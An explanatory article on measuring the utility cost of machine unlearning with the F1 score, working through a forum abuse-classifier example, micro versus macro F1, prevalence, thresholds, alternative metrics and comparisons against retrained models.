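# Measuring the utility cost of machine unlearning with the F1 score

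## Machine unlearning and the F1 score: the basic terms

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine learning model. The computer scientists Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most early work on it responded to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. After unlearning, a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, may perform somewhat worse. One way to measure this decline is the F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for both false alarms and misses. It suits tasks in which the category of interest is rare, because the more familiar measure, accuracy (the share of all examples classified correctly), can stay high even when the classifier gets much worse at identifying that category.

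### Why anyone removes training data

Suppose the operator of an online forum trains a text classifier to flag abusive posts, using 100,000 old posts labeled by moderators. Some users then close their accounts and withdraw consent to the use of their posts, 2,000 in total. *IDEA* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case: a user quits a social network and wants her data removed from the model that recommends friends. Deleting the posts from the forum's database is easy, but the classifier still carries their influence, because training has spread it across the model's parameters, the many adjustable numbers that determine its predictions.

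In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right to have their personal data erased on several grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. It makes exceptions for purposes such as public health and some research. Erasure is among the GDPR rights that people exercise most often, according to *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure*, a summary by the law firm Matheson. Regulators can also act without a request. An opinion on AI models from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) says that authorities may order a developer who processed personal data unlawfully to erase part of the training data or, where that is impossible, all of the data or the model itself. The opinion also mentions retraining as a possible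 remedy.

Data is sometimes removed because it is corrupt rather than private. A moderator may have mislabelled a batch of posts, or an attacker may have poisoned the data by planting examples that make the model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that removing corrupt data should improve a model, at least on the kind of input that the corruption affected, whereas removing sound but private data typically makes it worse. A small fall in F1 may therefore be normal after a privacy deletion, but after a clean-up it suggests that something went wrong.

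### Three models and three data sets

The full training data is D. The *forget set* S is the part to remove, here the 2,000 posts. The *retain set*, D∖S, is the other 98,000. The *test set* consists of held-out examples that no model trains on. In this example, the forum has 1,000 of them, also labeled.

The *original model* is the result of running the forum's training procedure on all of D. The *retrained model* is the result of running the same procedure from scratch on the retain set alone. The *unlearned model* is what an unlearning method produces from the original model, usually by adjusting its parameters rather than starting again.

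Retraining sets the standard because it produces the classifier that would exist if the 2,000 posts had never been in the training data, so no trace of them can remain. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report for the EDPB, treats deletion followed by retraining as an effective way to carry out erasure. Retraining works well for small models but is often prohibitively expensive for large ones, especially when many requests arrive. The developer must also still have the rest of the training data. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, note that training a modern deep learning model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Cheaper methods therefore try to imitate the retrained model.

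The standard fails when the forget set is incomplete. A deletion request specifies exactly which posts to remove, but a developer searching for poisoned data will rarely find all of it. In experiments on image classifiers, Goel and colleagues manipulated 1% of the training data and then retrained without 80% of the manipulated examples. The harm persisted because the other 20% were still in the retain set.

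An unlearned model should usually still classify the forgotten examples correctly. If the departed users' insults resemble everyone else's, the retrained model will flag most of them too, and so should the unlearned one. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make this point in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* and propose calling the task of removing particular examples' influence "untraining". They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, such as dangerous knowledge, of which the forget set holds only samples. Most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both, though the forum's problem is untraining.

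A benchmark in *Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows roughly how large these effects are. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort 108,000 news items into four topics, then retrained it without 30,000 of them. The retrained model's accuracy was only about two percentage points below the original's on the removed items, and the difference on the test set was negligible. These figures are accuracies, but F1 would probably have shown similar differences because the four topics were equally common and no single topic suffered noticeably. Accuracy would not be a safe guide to F1 for a rare class such as abusive posts.

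### Exact and approximate unlearning

An unlearning method is *exact* if it produces the same model as retraining would. Training involves chance, for instance in the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples, so retraining can produce different models, and "the same model" has to mean the same probability distribution over possible models. Mercuri and colleagues state the condition in terms of predictions, requiring the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models to have the same distribution for every training set, forget set and input. Retraining from scratch meets this condition trivially.

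The best-known way to meet it with less computation is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. Each training example influences only one of the models. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only that model, starting from a checkpoint saved before the example entered training. The time saved depends on how widely the deletions are scattered across the shards. In the news benchmark, which used eight shards, deleting four examples took about 435 seconds, compared with 540 seconds for retraining a single model from scratch. Deleting 30,000 scattered examples took about 980 seconds.

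Exact unlearning doesn't guarantee utility either. SISA gives the same result as retraining *the same collection of small models*, but Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) observe in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that such a collection may classify worse than one model trained on all the data. In the news benchmark, SISA's test accuracy was substantially lower than that of the single retrained model.

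An *approximate* method settles for coming close. One common recipe runs training in reverse on the forget set, changing the parameters so that the error there rises, and then repairs the damage with ordinary training steps on the retain set. In the news benchmark this took about 300 seconds. A formal definition, which borrows from the theory of differential privacy, states how close is close enough. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

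Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ,

and the inequality also holds with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero the two distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact. When ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. A guarantee of this kind would also cap the loss of utility. If retrained models averaged an F1 of 0.80 on some fixed test set, unlearned models would have to average at least 0.80/1.105, or about 0.72.

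That upper bound is loose, and in practice even a loose bound is seldom available. *Position* (2026) describes exact unlearning as rarely attainable for large-scale models, and for most approximate methods nobody has worked out ε and δ. Without these values, the loss of utility has to be measured.

### From the confusion matrix to F1

A confusion matrix is a table that sorts a classifier's predictions by whether they were right and in which direction they were wrong. Let 50 of the forum's 1,000 test posts be abusive, and call "abusive" the positive class. Suppose the original model flags 50 posts, 40 of them correctly:

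| | Model flags the post | Model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive (50 posts) | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Harmless (950 posts) | 10 false positives (FP) | 940 true negatives (TN) |

*Precision* is the share of flagged posts that really are abusive: TP/(TP + FP) = 40/50 = 0.80. *Recall* is the share of abusive posts that the model flags: TP/(TP + FN) = 40/50 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Substituting the counts and simplifying gives

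F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 80 / (80 + 10 + 10) = 0.80.

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of precision and recall, so high recall alone does not produce a high F1. A model that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.05, and its F1 would be about 0.10.

Accuracy in the same example is (40 + 940)/1,000, or 98%. This is much higher than the F1 score of 0.80 because accuracy includes the 940 true negatives, which are not in the F1 formula. A model that never flagged anything would still be 95% accurate, but its F1 score would be zero.

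Suppose the operator applies an unlearning method, and the unlearned model misses ten more abusive posts than the original did. TP drops to 30 and FN rises to 20. Accuracy falls only from 98% to 97%, which many readers would accept, but F1 falls from 0.80 to 60/90, or 0.67, and the forum lets through twice as many abusive posts. If the model had instead raised ten more false alarms, accuracy would also be 97%, but F1 would be 80/110, or 0.73. A lost true positive lowers F1 more than a new false alarm does because it reduces the numerator as well as adding an error.

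Only one class matters for the forum. When several classes matter, each has its own F1, and an analyst must choose whether to pool the counts over all classes (micro F1) or average the per-class scores (macro F1).

### What a drop in F1 leaves open

Researchers judge an unlearning method on forgetting, utility and speed, which are how completely it removes the influence of the forget set, how well the model still performs its task, and how much time the method saves over retraining. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues used all three in a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove the influence of some users' photographs from a model that estimates age from faces. Methods had to finish in roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes, and the organisers measured utility as accuracy on the retain and test sets.

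The three aims conflict. Leaving the original model unchanged takes no time and loses no utility, but it removes none of the data's influence, so a good F1 score is not evidence of forgetting. The news benchmark shows a milder version of this. Most of the approximate methods kept test accuracy close to the retrained model's but were still more accurate than it on the removed items, which suggests that some of those items' influence remained.

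Some published scores combine utility with forgetting, and these often rely on membership inference attacks. Such an attack uses a model's outputs to infer whether a particular example was in the training data. Evaluators commonly take a success rate near 50%, no better than guessing, as a sign that the model has forgotten the example. However, Shrishak warns that a well-built model may resist the attack without any unlearning.

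Most evaluations of approximate unlearning methods report accuracy, according to *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025). Mercuri and colleagues define a method's "effectiveness" as the absolute difference between the test scores of the unlearned and retrained models on any performance metric, so F1 can be used instead of accuracy.

Suppose the forum's operator reports that F1 fell from 0.80 for the original model to 0.76 after unlearning. If a retrained model scores 0.77, most of the fall comes from having fewer posts to train on, and the unlearning method accounts for only about 0.01. The same fall can be reported as 0.04 in absolute terms or as 5% of the starting score, but either figure means little unless the operator says which F1 was measured and on which data. The score is also noisy. With only 50 abusive posts in the test set, one more miss lowers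 F1 from 0.80 to 0.79, and training the same model again with different random numbers could easily change how it classifies several posts.

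## Which F1 is computed, and on which data

The F1 of 0.80 in the forum example is for a single class, abusive posts. When a paper reports one F1 for several classes, it is usually an average, and the same damage can look serious under one kind of average and negligible under another. The choice of examples used to score the models matters just as much.

### Micro, macro and weighted F1

Let TP_i, FP_i and FN_i be the true positives, false positives and false negatives when class i counts as the positive class, and let F1_i be the F1 that follows from them. For n classes, three averages are common:

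- Micro F1 = 2ΣTP_i / (2ΣTP_i + ΣFP_i + ΣFN_i)
- Macro F1 = (F1_1 + … + F1_n) / n
- Weighted F1 = π_1·F1_1 + … + π_n·F1_n, where π_i is the prevalence of class i, its share of the evaluated examples

Common classes dominate micro F1, whereas macro F1 gives every class the same weight, however rare.

The forum's posts fall into two classes, harmless and abusive. The original model's F1 for harmless posts is 1,880/1,900, or 0.99. The table compares the original model with the unlearned model that misses ten more abusive posts.

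| Score | Original model | Unlearned model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the abusive class | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.13 |
| Macro F1 | 0.895 | 0.825 | 0.07 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.01 |
| Micro F1 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.01 |

The ten misses lower F1 by 0.13 on the class that matters to the forum, but lower micro or weighted F1 by only about 0.01. Weighted F1 puts 95% of its weight on harmless posts here, so it behaves much like accuracy. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. Weighted F1 is harder to interpret and can rise when a classifier makes an additional mistake.

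### When micro F1 is just accuracy

In the table, micro F1 equals the accuracies given earlier for the two models, 98% and 97%. This is no coincidence. Suppose that every example has exactly one true label, that the classifier predicts exactly one label for it, and that the average includes every class. Each mistake then enters the pooled counts twice, as a false positive for the predicted class and as a false negative for the true one. With C correct predictions and E mistakes, ΣTP_i = C and ΣFP_i = ΣFN_i = E, so

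Micro F1 = 2C / (2C + E + E) = C / (C + E) = accuracy.

The equality fails if examples can have several labels, or if the analyst leaves a class out of the pool. Leaving out "harmless" brings the forum's score back to 0.80.

Many of the unlearning papers that report F1 study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network partly from their neighbours. A typical task is to assign each paper in a citation network to one research topic, so the conditions of the proof hold whenever the average is micro F1. Guo and Cao say they use micro F1. Dong and colleagues list "F1 score" as their measure of utility without naming an average. *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines F1 as the harmonic average of precision and recall, which does not specify how to combine the classes.

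*Erase then Rectify* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2024) also reports a plain "F1", but its scores on the CiteSeer citation network indicate that this is almost certainly accuracy. CiteSeer has 3,327 nodes, of which 90% are used for training and 333 for testing, and each score is averaged over ten runs. If the score is accuracy, each average must be a whole number of correct predictions divided by 3,330. Only about a third of percentages with two decimals fit this pattern, but all 18 CiteSeer scores in the paper's main comparison do. For example, the retrained model's 76.76% is 2,556/3,330. A macro average would fit only by chance. Of the 20 CiteSeer scores reported by Dong and colleagues, 18 pass the same check, assuming 333 test nodes and three runs, while only about two would be expected to pass by chance.

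In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, an earlier unlearning method called GIF scores 62.88% on CiteSeer with one type of network. This is about 14 points below the retrained model, or about 46 more misclassified nodes out of 333. The score would be the same whether those 46 were spread over all six topics or came mostly from one. Readers can therefore compare such figures with accuracies from other papers, but the figures are not evidence about rare classes.

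### Two formulas for macro F1

"Macro F1" is ambiguous as well. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. One is the mean of the per-class F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision over the classes, averages recall over the classes, and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages:

F1 of averages = 2·P̄·R̄ / (P̄ + R̄).

*Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021), for example, uses this second version. Opitz and Burst proved that this version is never lower than the mean of the per-class F1 scores. The two are equal only when precision equals recall in every class, and they can differ by almost 0.5.

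The two formulas differ most when a classifier strongly favours one class. Opitz and Burst give a two-class example in which a model gets 100 examples of each class right and makes 10,000 mistakes. If the mistakes are evenly divided between the classes, both formulas give 0.02. If all 10,000 are in one direction, the mean of the per-class scores is still 0.02, but the F1 of averages rises to 0.50. One class now has perfect precision and the other perfect recall, which raises average precision and average recall even though neither class scores well on both.

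An unlearning method can easily produce this kind of imbalance, for instance by running training in reverse on a forget set of mostly abusive posts. Suppose the forum's model flags only ten posts after unlearning, all of them abusive. Abusive posts then have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.20. The original model scored 0.895 under both formulas. The mean of the per-class scores falls to 0.66, a loss of 0.24, while the F1 of averages falls only to 0.74, a loss of 0.15.

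The choice can also reverse a ranking. In another of Opitz and Burst's examples, biasing a classifier towards one class raises the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the mean of the per-class scores from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend the mean of the per-class scores, called "macro F1" below, and ask researchers to at least say which formula they used. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. One team discovered too late that the organisers had used the other formula for macro F1.

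### A point of F1 is not a fixed number of errors

Even with the formula settled, equal losses of F1 do not stand for equal numbers of mistakes. With 50 abusive posts in the test set and false positives fixed at ten, F1 simplifies to 2TP/(TP + 60), and successive losses of ten true positives have growing effects:

| True positives | Errors per true positive | F1 | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
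| 40 | 0.5 | 0.80 | |
| 30 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Accuracy falls by exactly one point at each step. F1 behaves differently because it depends only on the ratio of errors to true positives, as its reciprocal makes clear:

1/F1 = 1 + (FP + FN) / (2TP).

Losing a true positive changes this ratio more when there are fewer of them. An unlearning method tested on a weak classifier can therefore seem more harmful than one tested on a strong classifier, even if both cause ten extra misses. Publishing the counts with the scores removes the ambiguity.

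### The share of positive examples

F1 also depends on how common the positive class is in the evaluation data. Let t be the true positive rate (another name for recall), f the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that the model flags, and r the ratio of positive to negative examples. Then

precision = rt / (rt + f) and F1 = 2rt / (rt + r + f).

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) uses this kind of relationship to predict how precision and F1 change with r. The forum's original model has t = 0.80 and f = 10/950, or about 0.011. With 5% abusive posts, its F1 is 0.80. With the same error rates, it would score 0.88 if half the posts were abusive and 0.56 if 1% were. Flagging every post, which is useless as a classifier, gives an F1 of only about 0.10 on the forum's test set but would give 0.67 at 50% prevalence, so a score that is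 respectable on one test set can be worthless on another.

In unlearning, a removal can change the evaluation data as well as the training data. The departing users may have posts in the forum's test set, and their deletion requests would cover these too. Suppose the operator deletes 25 abusive test posts and no harmless ones, and the error rates on the remaining posts stay the same. The original model now has 20 true positives, 5 false negatives and 10 false positives, so its F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.73 even though the classifier has not changed.

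The remedy is to score the original, retrained and unlearned models on the same surviving test posts. Sometimes this is impossible, for instance because the operator has kept only the old confusion matrix. Opitz describes a correction for such cases, prevalence calibration, which rescales the counts to give every class the same share of the data. With this correction, the forum's counts give an F1 of 0.88 both before and after the deletion.

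Calibration has two weaknesses. After the deletion, each abusive post counts 38 times as much as a harmless one, so a few unusual posts can change the score a lot. Calibration also corrects only for the change in class shares. If the departed users wrote crude insults that any classifier would catch, the remaining abusive posts are harder to detect on average, and rescaling the classes cannot correct the resulting drop in recall.

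Removing data from a graph can change the test inputs even when the list of test examples stays the same. A graph neural network classifies a user partly from that user's contacts, so deleting one user changes the inputs for their friends. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the training and test nodes in separate graphs, as Yang and colleagues do.

### The decision threshold

Most classifiers give each example a score, often a probability, and flag the example if the score exceeds a threshold. F1 therefore depends on both the classifier and the threshold. An unlearned model might rank the forum's posts exactly as the original did but give them all lower scores. If it flags only 25 posts at the old threshold, 24 of them correctly, its F1 is 48/75, or 0.64. Lowering the threshold until it flags 50 posts restores the original 0.80 without any training, because the model still distinguishes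 abusive posts from harmless ones as well as before.

The best threshold for F1 depends on how good the classifier is. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged posts plus the number of abusive posts. Flagging one more post, with probability p of being abusive, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is therefore half the highest F1 it can reach. That is 0.40 for a model that can reach 0.80 and 0.33 for one that can reach 0.67. A threshold tuned for the original model will usually be too high for a weaker unlearned one.

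The original and unlearned models can usefully be compared in two ways. Keeping the deployed threshold shows what the forum's users would experience if the operator only swapped the models. Choosing a new threshold for each model shows how much of the loss remains after this simple adjustment. The operator should choose each new threshold on a separate validation set, because tuning on the test set inflates the score. Tuning the threshold only for the original model mixes the two comparisons and exaggerates the harm.

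With more than two classes, a classifier normally predicts the class with the highest score, so there is no explicit threshold to adjust. But the same problem can arise if unlearning lowers all the scores for one class, because the model will then predict that class less often, even if it still ranks the examples within the class correctly.

### Removing a whole class

Some unlearning experiments remove every training example of one class, such as all pictures of one kind of animal, which leaves a gap in the average F1 across classes. Consider a model with ten classes, nine with an F1 of 0.90 and one with 0.50. Its macro F1 is (9 × 0.90 + 0.50)/10, or 0.86. Now suppose unlearning removes the weak class and leaves the other nine scores unchanged.

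| Treatment of the removed class | Macro F1 after unlearning | Before–after change |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the average | 0.90 | −0.04 (an apparent gain) |
| Count it as zero | 0.81 | 0.05 (an apparent loss) |

Neither change reflects how well the model handles the nine classes it should still recognise. An analyst may make the choice without noticing. If the test set no longer contains the removed class and the model never predicts it, the F1 for that class is 0/0, which Opitz and Burst, for example, set to zero by convention. Software that does the same will report a loss of five points unless the analyst removes the class from the list.

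A sound comparison uses the same nine classes for every model, which here gives an F1 of 0.90 both before and after unlearning. It should also use the same examples, because an unlearned model that is still tested on pictures of the removed class must assign each one to another class, where it counts as a false positive.

Including the removed class in the test set can change the score considerably, even for micro F1. Suppose the test set has 100 pictures of each of the ten classes. The unlearned model classifies 810 of the 900 retained-class pictures correctly, confuses the other 90 among the retained classes, and assigns all 100 removed-class pictures to retained classes. Accuracy is 0.90 on the 900 retained-class pictures and 0.81 on all 1,000. Micro F1 over the nine retained classes, with all 1,000 pictures in the test set, is 1,620/(1,620 + 190 + 90), or 0.85. All three figures are correct,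 but only the first isolates performance on the retained classes. The last would be relevant if the deployed model will continue to receive pictures of the removed class.

### Retained training data or test data

A model's F1 on the retain set measures how well it reproduces labels it was trained on. Its F1 on the test set measures how well it generalises to new examples, so only the test score indicates how the classifier will label the forum's future posts.

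The term "retain accuracy" can refer to accuracy on either training or test data. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, define it as accuracy on the retained training data. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, first describe it as accuracy "on the remaining data", which suggests the same thing, but their appendix defines it as accuracy on test examples of the retained classes. The test-set definition makes sense only when unlearning removes a class or other recognisable group, as in their experiments. If the forget set is a random sample, as it may be after scattered deletion requests, no part of the test set corresponds to it.

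Papers that report F1 have the same problem. Yang and colleagues say they measure F1 "on the remaining dataset", which they define as the training data minus the forget set, but they also call the test nodes "the remaining nodes". The pattern in their CiteSeer scores suggests that they computed F1 on the 333 test nodes.

The two scores can differ widely. To make membership inference attacks easier, Tsiolakis and colleagues deliberately trained their models for too long, until accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher on the training data than on test data. A reader who mistook one kind of "retain accuracy" for the other would badly misjudge such a model's performance.

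The scores can also move independently. Suppose an unlearning method ends with repair training on the retain set. F1 on that set might stay at 0.99 while F1 on the test set falls from 0.80 to 0.74, and an evaluation on the retain set alone would show no loss. If F1 on the retain set instead falls from 0.99 to 0.93 and the test score stays at 0.80, the model has probably just memorised less, which does not make it worse for the forum's users.

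Utility should therefore be measured by F1 on the test set. F1 on the retain set is still useful for diagnosis, since a drop there can show that the method has disturbed the model more than the test score indicates. F1 on the forget set is relevant to assessing forgetting.

### What other measures add

Critics have attacked F1 itself. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls the family of scores to which it belongs unsuitable in most contexts. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, warn that both accuracy and F1 can give inflated results on imbalanced data. Their preferred alternative uses all four cells of the confusion matrix:

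MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0. Another candidate is balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of per-class recall, which Opitz calls macro recall. The table compares these measures on the forum's test set. The last row lists MCC as zero by convention because its formula gives 0/0.

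| Model | F1 (abusive) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Ten more misses | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Forty more false alarms | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |

F1 and MCC nearly coincide here, so switching to MCC would change little. The warning about inflated scores applies when the positive class is the common one. If the forum counted "harmless" as positive, the model that flags nothing would have an F1 of 0.97, but its MCC would still be zero. An analyst can avoid this inflation by making the rare class positive or by using macro F1. However, Opitz shows that MCC, like F1, depends on prevalence, and that an additional error can sometimes raise MCC.

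Balanced accuracy does not depend on prevalence, since it uses only the error rates within each class. It is the better choice when the operator does not know how common abuse will be in future, or when the old and new test sets have different class shares. For a rare class, however, it barely falls when false alarms increase, even though moderators who review every flagged post would notice them immediately. With forty more false alarms, most of the flagged posts are harmless, yet balanced accuracy falls by only two points, while F1 falls by 23.

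The choice of metric can decide which model looks best. Opitz re-scored the entries in a 2017 contest to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two official winners had a balanced accuracy of 68.1% and an accuracy of 65.1%. The fifth-place system had a lower balanced accuracy, 66.9%, but the highest accuracy among the top eight, 66.4%. Its recall also varied much less across the three classes, from 64% to 70%, compared with 51% to 83% for the winner.

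Unlike these measures, ranking measures can register a change in the model's scores that leaves every label the same. The best known is ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abusive post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It needs no threshold, so it would show that the unlearned model with uniformly lower scores had lost none of its ability to rank posts. However, it can be high even when precision is poor. Chicco and Jurman (2023) point out in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* that a high MCC always comes with a high ROC AUC, but not vice versa.

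A common alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object that this area averages precision arithmetically, whereas F1 is a harmonic mean. In their experiments, the area could easily favour a model with a lower expected F1. They propose rescaling both axes so that the area reflects expected F1, which makes their version well suited to use alongside F1 for comparing models across thresholds.

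Log loss detects even smaller changes. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If unlearning lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.60 for some post, the label is still right and F1 does not change, but the post's loss rises from 0.05 to 0.51. A related property is calibration, which means that about 70% of the posts to which the model gives a 70% chance of being abusive are in fact abusive. Both matter if the forum removes posts automatically when the model is confident and sends the doubtful ones to a moderator, because unlearning could double the moderators' workload without changing F1.

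The argument for keeping F1 is that it suits the task. Flach and Kull describe precision-recall analysis as suited to applications in which true negatives "do not add value", and nobody on the forum benefits from learning that the model left another thousand ordinary posts alone. The forum needs to know how much abuse the model catches and what share of its flags are wrong, and F1 falls when either gets worse. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, but a forum that considers missed abuse worse than false alarms can use the more general F-measure, which can give recall more weight.

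Opitz declines to name a best metric and advises researchers to justify their choice, state the formula and report more than one number. The forum can do this with little effort. If it reports the four confusion matrix counts for each model, readers can compute F1, accuracy, balanced accuracy and MCC, and adjust for a different prevalence. Log loss or a ranking measure, computed from the same predictions, captures changes that those counts do not reflect.

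## Comparing with the model before removal or with a retrained one

Once the forum's operator has fixed the formula, the test posts and the rule for setting the threshold, the original, retrained and unlearned models each have one F1 score. The differences between these scores are linked:

F1(original) − F1(unlearned) = [F1(original) − F1(retrained)] + [F1(retrained) − F1(unlearned)]

The *before–after change* equals the *removal effect* (the F1 lost by having less data) plus the *gap to retraining* (the F1 lost by using an unlearning method instead of retraining). For all three, a positive number is a loss.

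The retrained model's score cancels on the right-hand side, so the equation holds for any three scores, including averages over several runs. The interpretation holds only if the scores are comparable, so the threshold cannot be retuned for just one model.

### The same drop from different causes

The table applies the equation to five invented cases.

| Case | Original | Retrained | Unlearned | Before–after change | Removal effect | Gap to retraining |
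|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable data removed | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Redundant data removed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Bad labels removed | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Better than retraining | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Method does nothing | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

F1 can fall from 0.90 to 0.85 after unlearning whether the removed data were valuable or redundant. If the data were valuable and full retraining would have lowered F1 to 0.86, a better unlearning method could recover only about 0.01. If they were redundant and retraining would have kept F1 at 0.90, the unlearning method caused the entire 0.05 drop. An engineer who knew only the scores before and after unlearning could not tell whether the method needed work.

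When the operator removes bad labels, F1 rises from 0.80 to 0.82, but retraining would have raised it to 0.86. The method therefore achieved only a third of the improvement possible with retraining, a shortfall that comparing only with the model before removal would miss.

*Not Every Subject Should Stay* (Vedernikov, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. The model's task was to rate how engaged a person in a video is on a four-level scale. Labels for such data are subjective, and some people's clips may mislead a model more than they help it. Vedernikov trained a model on everyone, ranked people by the model's average loss on their clips, and removed the three people with the highest loss. One unlearning method adjusted only the model's last layers, making it fit the removed clips less closely while keeping its other predictions steady. A simpler alternative briefly continued training on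 the retained clips.

| EngageNet data set | Accuracy (%) | Correct out of 1,071 clips | Before–after change | Gap to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.91 | 738 | | |
| Retrained | 70.68 | 757 | | |
| Unlearned | 70.49 | 755 | −1.58 | 0.19 |
| Brief extra training | 69.56 | 745 | −0.65 | 1.12 |

These accuracies equal micro F1 over all four classes. Both low-compute methods, brief extra training and unlearning, improved on the original model. Only the comparison with retraining shows that the extra training missed most of the available gain, while the unlearning method came within two clips of the retrained model. On a second data set, DAiSEE, the original model scored 64.74%, the unlearned model 66.09% and the retrained one 66.20%. The margins are small enough for run-to-run noise to matter.

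The effect of removal depended on how many people Vedernikov removed. On EngageNet, retraining without the highest-ranked person gained 1.02 points, compared with 1.77 without the top three and 1.49 without the top five. The fourth- and fifth-ranked people were apparently more useful than harmful. These figures all come from retrained models, so they measure the effect of removing the data, not the effect of the unlearning method.

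### When an unlearned model beats retraining

Suppose the original model has an F1 score of 0.90 and a model retrained without the forget set scores 0.86, so that those data account for 0.04 of the original's score. If the unlearned model scores 0.89, it has kept 0.03 of that gain, most likely because it has also kept much of the forget set's influence.

The method that does nothing always has a before–after change of zero, which is the best possible result if a drop from the original is treated as the harm done by unlearning. Its gap to retraining is −0.04, which at least looks odd. But if the data to be removed are redundant, the original and retrained models may both score 0.90. Doing nothing then gives zero on both measures, and only a test of forgetting can show that the model has forgotten nothing.

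Researchers disagree about how to read a negative gap. Dong and colleagues tested their unlearning method on Cora, a citation network, using GAT, a type of graph neural network. The unlearned model scored 84.38 and the retrained one 83.76, and they count this in the method's favour. Guo and Cao (2026) study methods that add random noise to the parameters to hide what remains of the forgotten data. In *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, they write that beating the retrained model "typically indicates under-noise", meaning that the method added too little noise and the unlearning failed.

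Neither reading is safe on its own. If the test set held a tenth of Cora's 2,708 papers, a lead of 0.62 points is about two papers, which could easily be due to chance. An unlearned model may also have had more training steps in total than the retrained one, which can improve its score for reasons unrelated to the forget set. A negative gap is best treated as a reason to check forgetting more closely. Readers can only spot one if the gap is reported with its sign, which is lost in an absolute difference like the one Guo and Cao use in an appendix.

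### The argument for the retrained model as the reference

Guo and Cao also give the most explicit argument against judging a method by the before–after change. It runs roughly as follows:

- Deletion requests are biased. They cluster by user, by country or by sensitive topic.
- Removing a biased selection changes the make-up of the training data.
- The retrained model may therefore score differently from the original on the same test set.
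- A certified unlearning method, one with an (ε, δ) guarantee, promises a model close to the retrained one, not to the original.
- The difference in F1 between the original and unlearned models is therefore a misleading measure of the method.

The second step is a matter of counting. Suppose a group, such as abusive posts, has a members among n training examples, and the operator deletes m examples, d of them from the group. The group's share of the retain set is then

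(a − d) / (n − m),

which equals its old share, a/n, only if the operator deletes the same fraction of the group as of the whole, so that d/a = m/n. In the forum, suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 training posts are abusive. If 100 of the 2,000 deleted posts are abusive, the share stays at 5%. If the departing users came from a hostile corner of the forum and 1,500 of their posts were abusive, it falls to 3,500/98,000, or 3.6%.

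Guo and Cao prove a departure from the original training set, which is enough for their argument. They state this result as a departure from the population that the data came from, which is not quite right, because any finite sample differs a little from its population and a biased deletion could even bring the two closer.

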